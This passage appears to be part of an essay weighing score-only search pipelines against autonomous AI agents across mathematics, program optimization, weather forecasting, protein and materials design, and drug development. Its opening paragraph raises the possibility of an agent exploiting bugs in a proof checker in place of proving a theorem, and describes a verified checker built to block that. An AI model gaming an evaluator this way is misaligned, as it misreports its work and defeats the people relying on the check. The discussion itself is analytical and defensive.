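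An agent could in theory cheat by exploiting a bug in the checker instead of proving the theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models found a number of bugs in Lean's core and in other checkers during 2026, but that Breitner hasn't seen an agent try to exploit one unless asked to. In response to the concern, he built a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, and the community used it on the Riemann proof. Few other sciences can make their evaluators this hard to game, which is a good reason to let agents work freely in mathematics.

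A score-only pipeline could become competitive here if someone found a way to grade unfinished proofs. Counting proved lemmas would work poorly, because a search could raise the count by proving lemmas that lead nowhere. Agents can already use partial results without such a score. Shepherd (2026) points out in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* that a solution to an easier problem went back into the search in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work.

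### Program optimization and machine-learning research

Companies have already benefited financially from score-only pipelines in programming. Novikov and colleagues reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The score was easy to define, Google could test rules on records of past workloads, and even a small gain was worth a lot of money.

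Tests of this kind are cheap, so the formula would favour pipelines if agents' candidates cost 50 times as much. But agents have usually scored higher for the same money. A pipeline that also learns may do better than one with a fixed model. Farahbakhsh and colleagues include published results from TTT-Discover, which keeps a preset search but retrains its model on each problem. It beat CORAL, whose agents direct their own search, on seven of the eight tasks where their results could be compared, and lost to AgentDiscover on all eight. TTT-Discover used a much smaller model and a different budget, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests pipelines still have room to improve.

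Overfitting is a bigger danger for program optimization than for circle packing, because users need the program to work on new inputs. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored four pipelines' best AtCoder programs on the private tests that determine official contest results. Two of the pipelines had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one contest, OpenEvolve's search raised its private rating by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's search lowered its private rating by 1,610 despite raising its public score. Companies therefore need private tests whichever kind of system they use.

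Machine-learning research has similar tasks at a wider range of costs. Training a tiny model might cost a few cents, so a pipeline can try thousands of variations. If a training run costs $1,000, however, an agent needs only a slightly better success rate to be worth using, and one that reads the training logs before choosing the next run could easily achieve that. Researchers often compromise by testing ideas on small models, but some ideas that help a small model don't help a large one, so a better score on the small model doesn't always mean progress toward the real goal.

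Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. This prediction applies most directly to tasks such as reducing a model's error with a fixed amount of computing. No comparable test exists for whether a research direction is worth a year of work, and people at the leading laboratories still make most of those decisions.

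### Weather prediction

Weather models learn from a score, but they don't use AlphaEvolve's loop. During training, a program compares forecasts of past weather with what happened, and a preset procedure adjusts the model to reduce the error. The finished model makes forecasts but doesn't plan, run experiments or choose what to study.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model shows how well this can work. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that through September 6 of the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their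 strength about as well.

Weather forecasting suits score-only pipelines because the score measures what forecasters want, which is an accurate prediction. They can compare a storm's predicted path with its actual path a few days later, and a model can't game that comparison because the storm hasn't happened when the forecast is made. Archives of past weather also provide a great many training examples without new experiments.

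Agents might still help design the next model, but the small number of hurricanes makes this risky. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 designs that are all equally good, and luck changes each one's measured error by about 5%. The top scorer will look about 16% better than average on the storms used for testing, and the advantage will disappear the next year. Only a new season provides a fair test, so progress would be slow to confirm. An agent might contribute more by choosing where aircraft should take measurements, since that would give the forecast new information.

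### Proteins and materials

Designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, is a good example of screening candidates on a computer before testing them in the laboratory. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa et al., 2025) describes an automated pipeline that designs binders using AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Between 10% and 100% of the designs tested in the laboratory worked, depending on the target.

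A high success rate leaves little for an agent to improve. If a laboratory test costs $200, a pipeline with a 10% success rate needs about $2,000 of tests to find one binder, and one with a 50% success rate needs about $400. A perfect agent would still need one $200 test, so it could save at most $1,800 per binder in the first case and $200 in the second. These savings are small compared with the cost of turning a binder into a medicine.

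An agent is more useful where the pipeline's score is unreliable. A search that maximizes AlphaFold's confidence can find proteins whose predicted structures are wrong despite high confidence. A protein that binds to its target may also bind to other molecules, as the agents in the aptamer project discovered.

Candidate materials are easier to evaluate, because physics calculations can estimate whether a crystal is stable. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) used neural networks to pick promising crystals, checked them with such calculations, and trained the networks on the results. Over several rounds, the share of selected crystals that proved stable rose from under 10% to over 80%, without an agent making any of the choices. The project found 2.2 million candidate structures and added 381,000 to the list of materials predicted to be most stable.

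The score measured stability, but chemists also want materials that are new, useful and possible to make. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the published list and found little evidence of compounds that met all these standards. A company that already knows which computable property it needs can rely on a pipeline, but making the material and identifying the product will still take experiments and judgement.

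### Drug development

No computer program can score a drug's effect on patients, so a score-only pipeline can handle only parts of drug development, such as designing a molecule that binds tightly. Because feedback is slow and noisy, as Zitnik and co-authors describe, whoever makes the best use of each result has an advantage.

Under the cost formula, a small rise in the success rate could save a lot of money. If taking a drug through development costs $100 million and one drug in ten succeeds, each success costs $1 billion. Raising the success rate to 11% would save about $91 million per success, so the price of running an agent would hardly matter. But an expert with a proposal tool could make the same gain, and the formula can't be used to tell whether the agent or the expert would have better judgement.

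Clinical trials will be slow to show whether agents choose drugs better than people do. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 11%, researchers would have to follow about 15,000 drugs chosen by agents and another 15,000 chosen by people. Detecting a doubling to 20% would still take about 200 drugs in each group.
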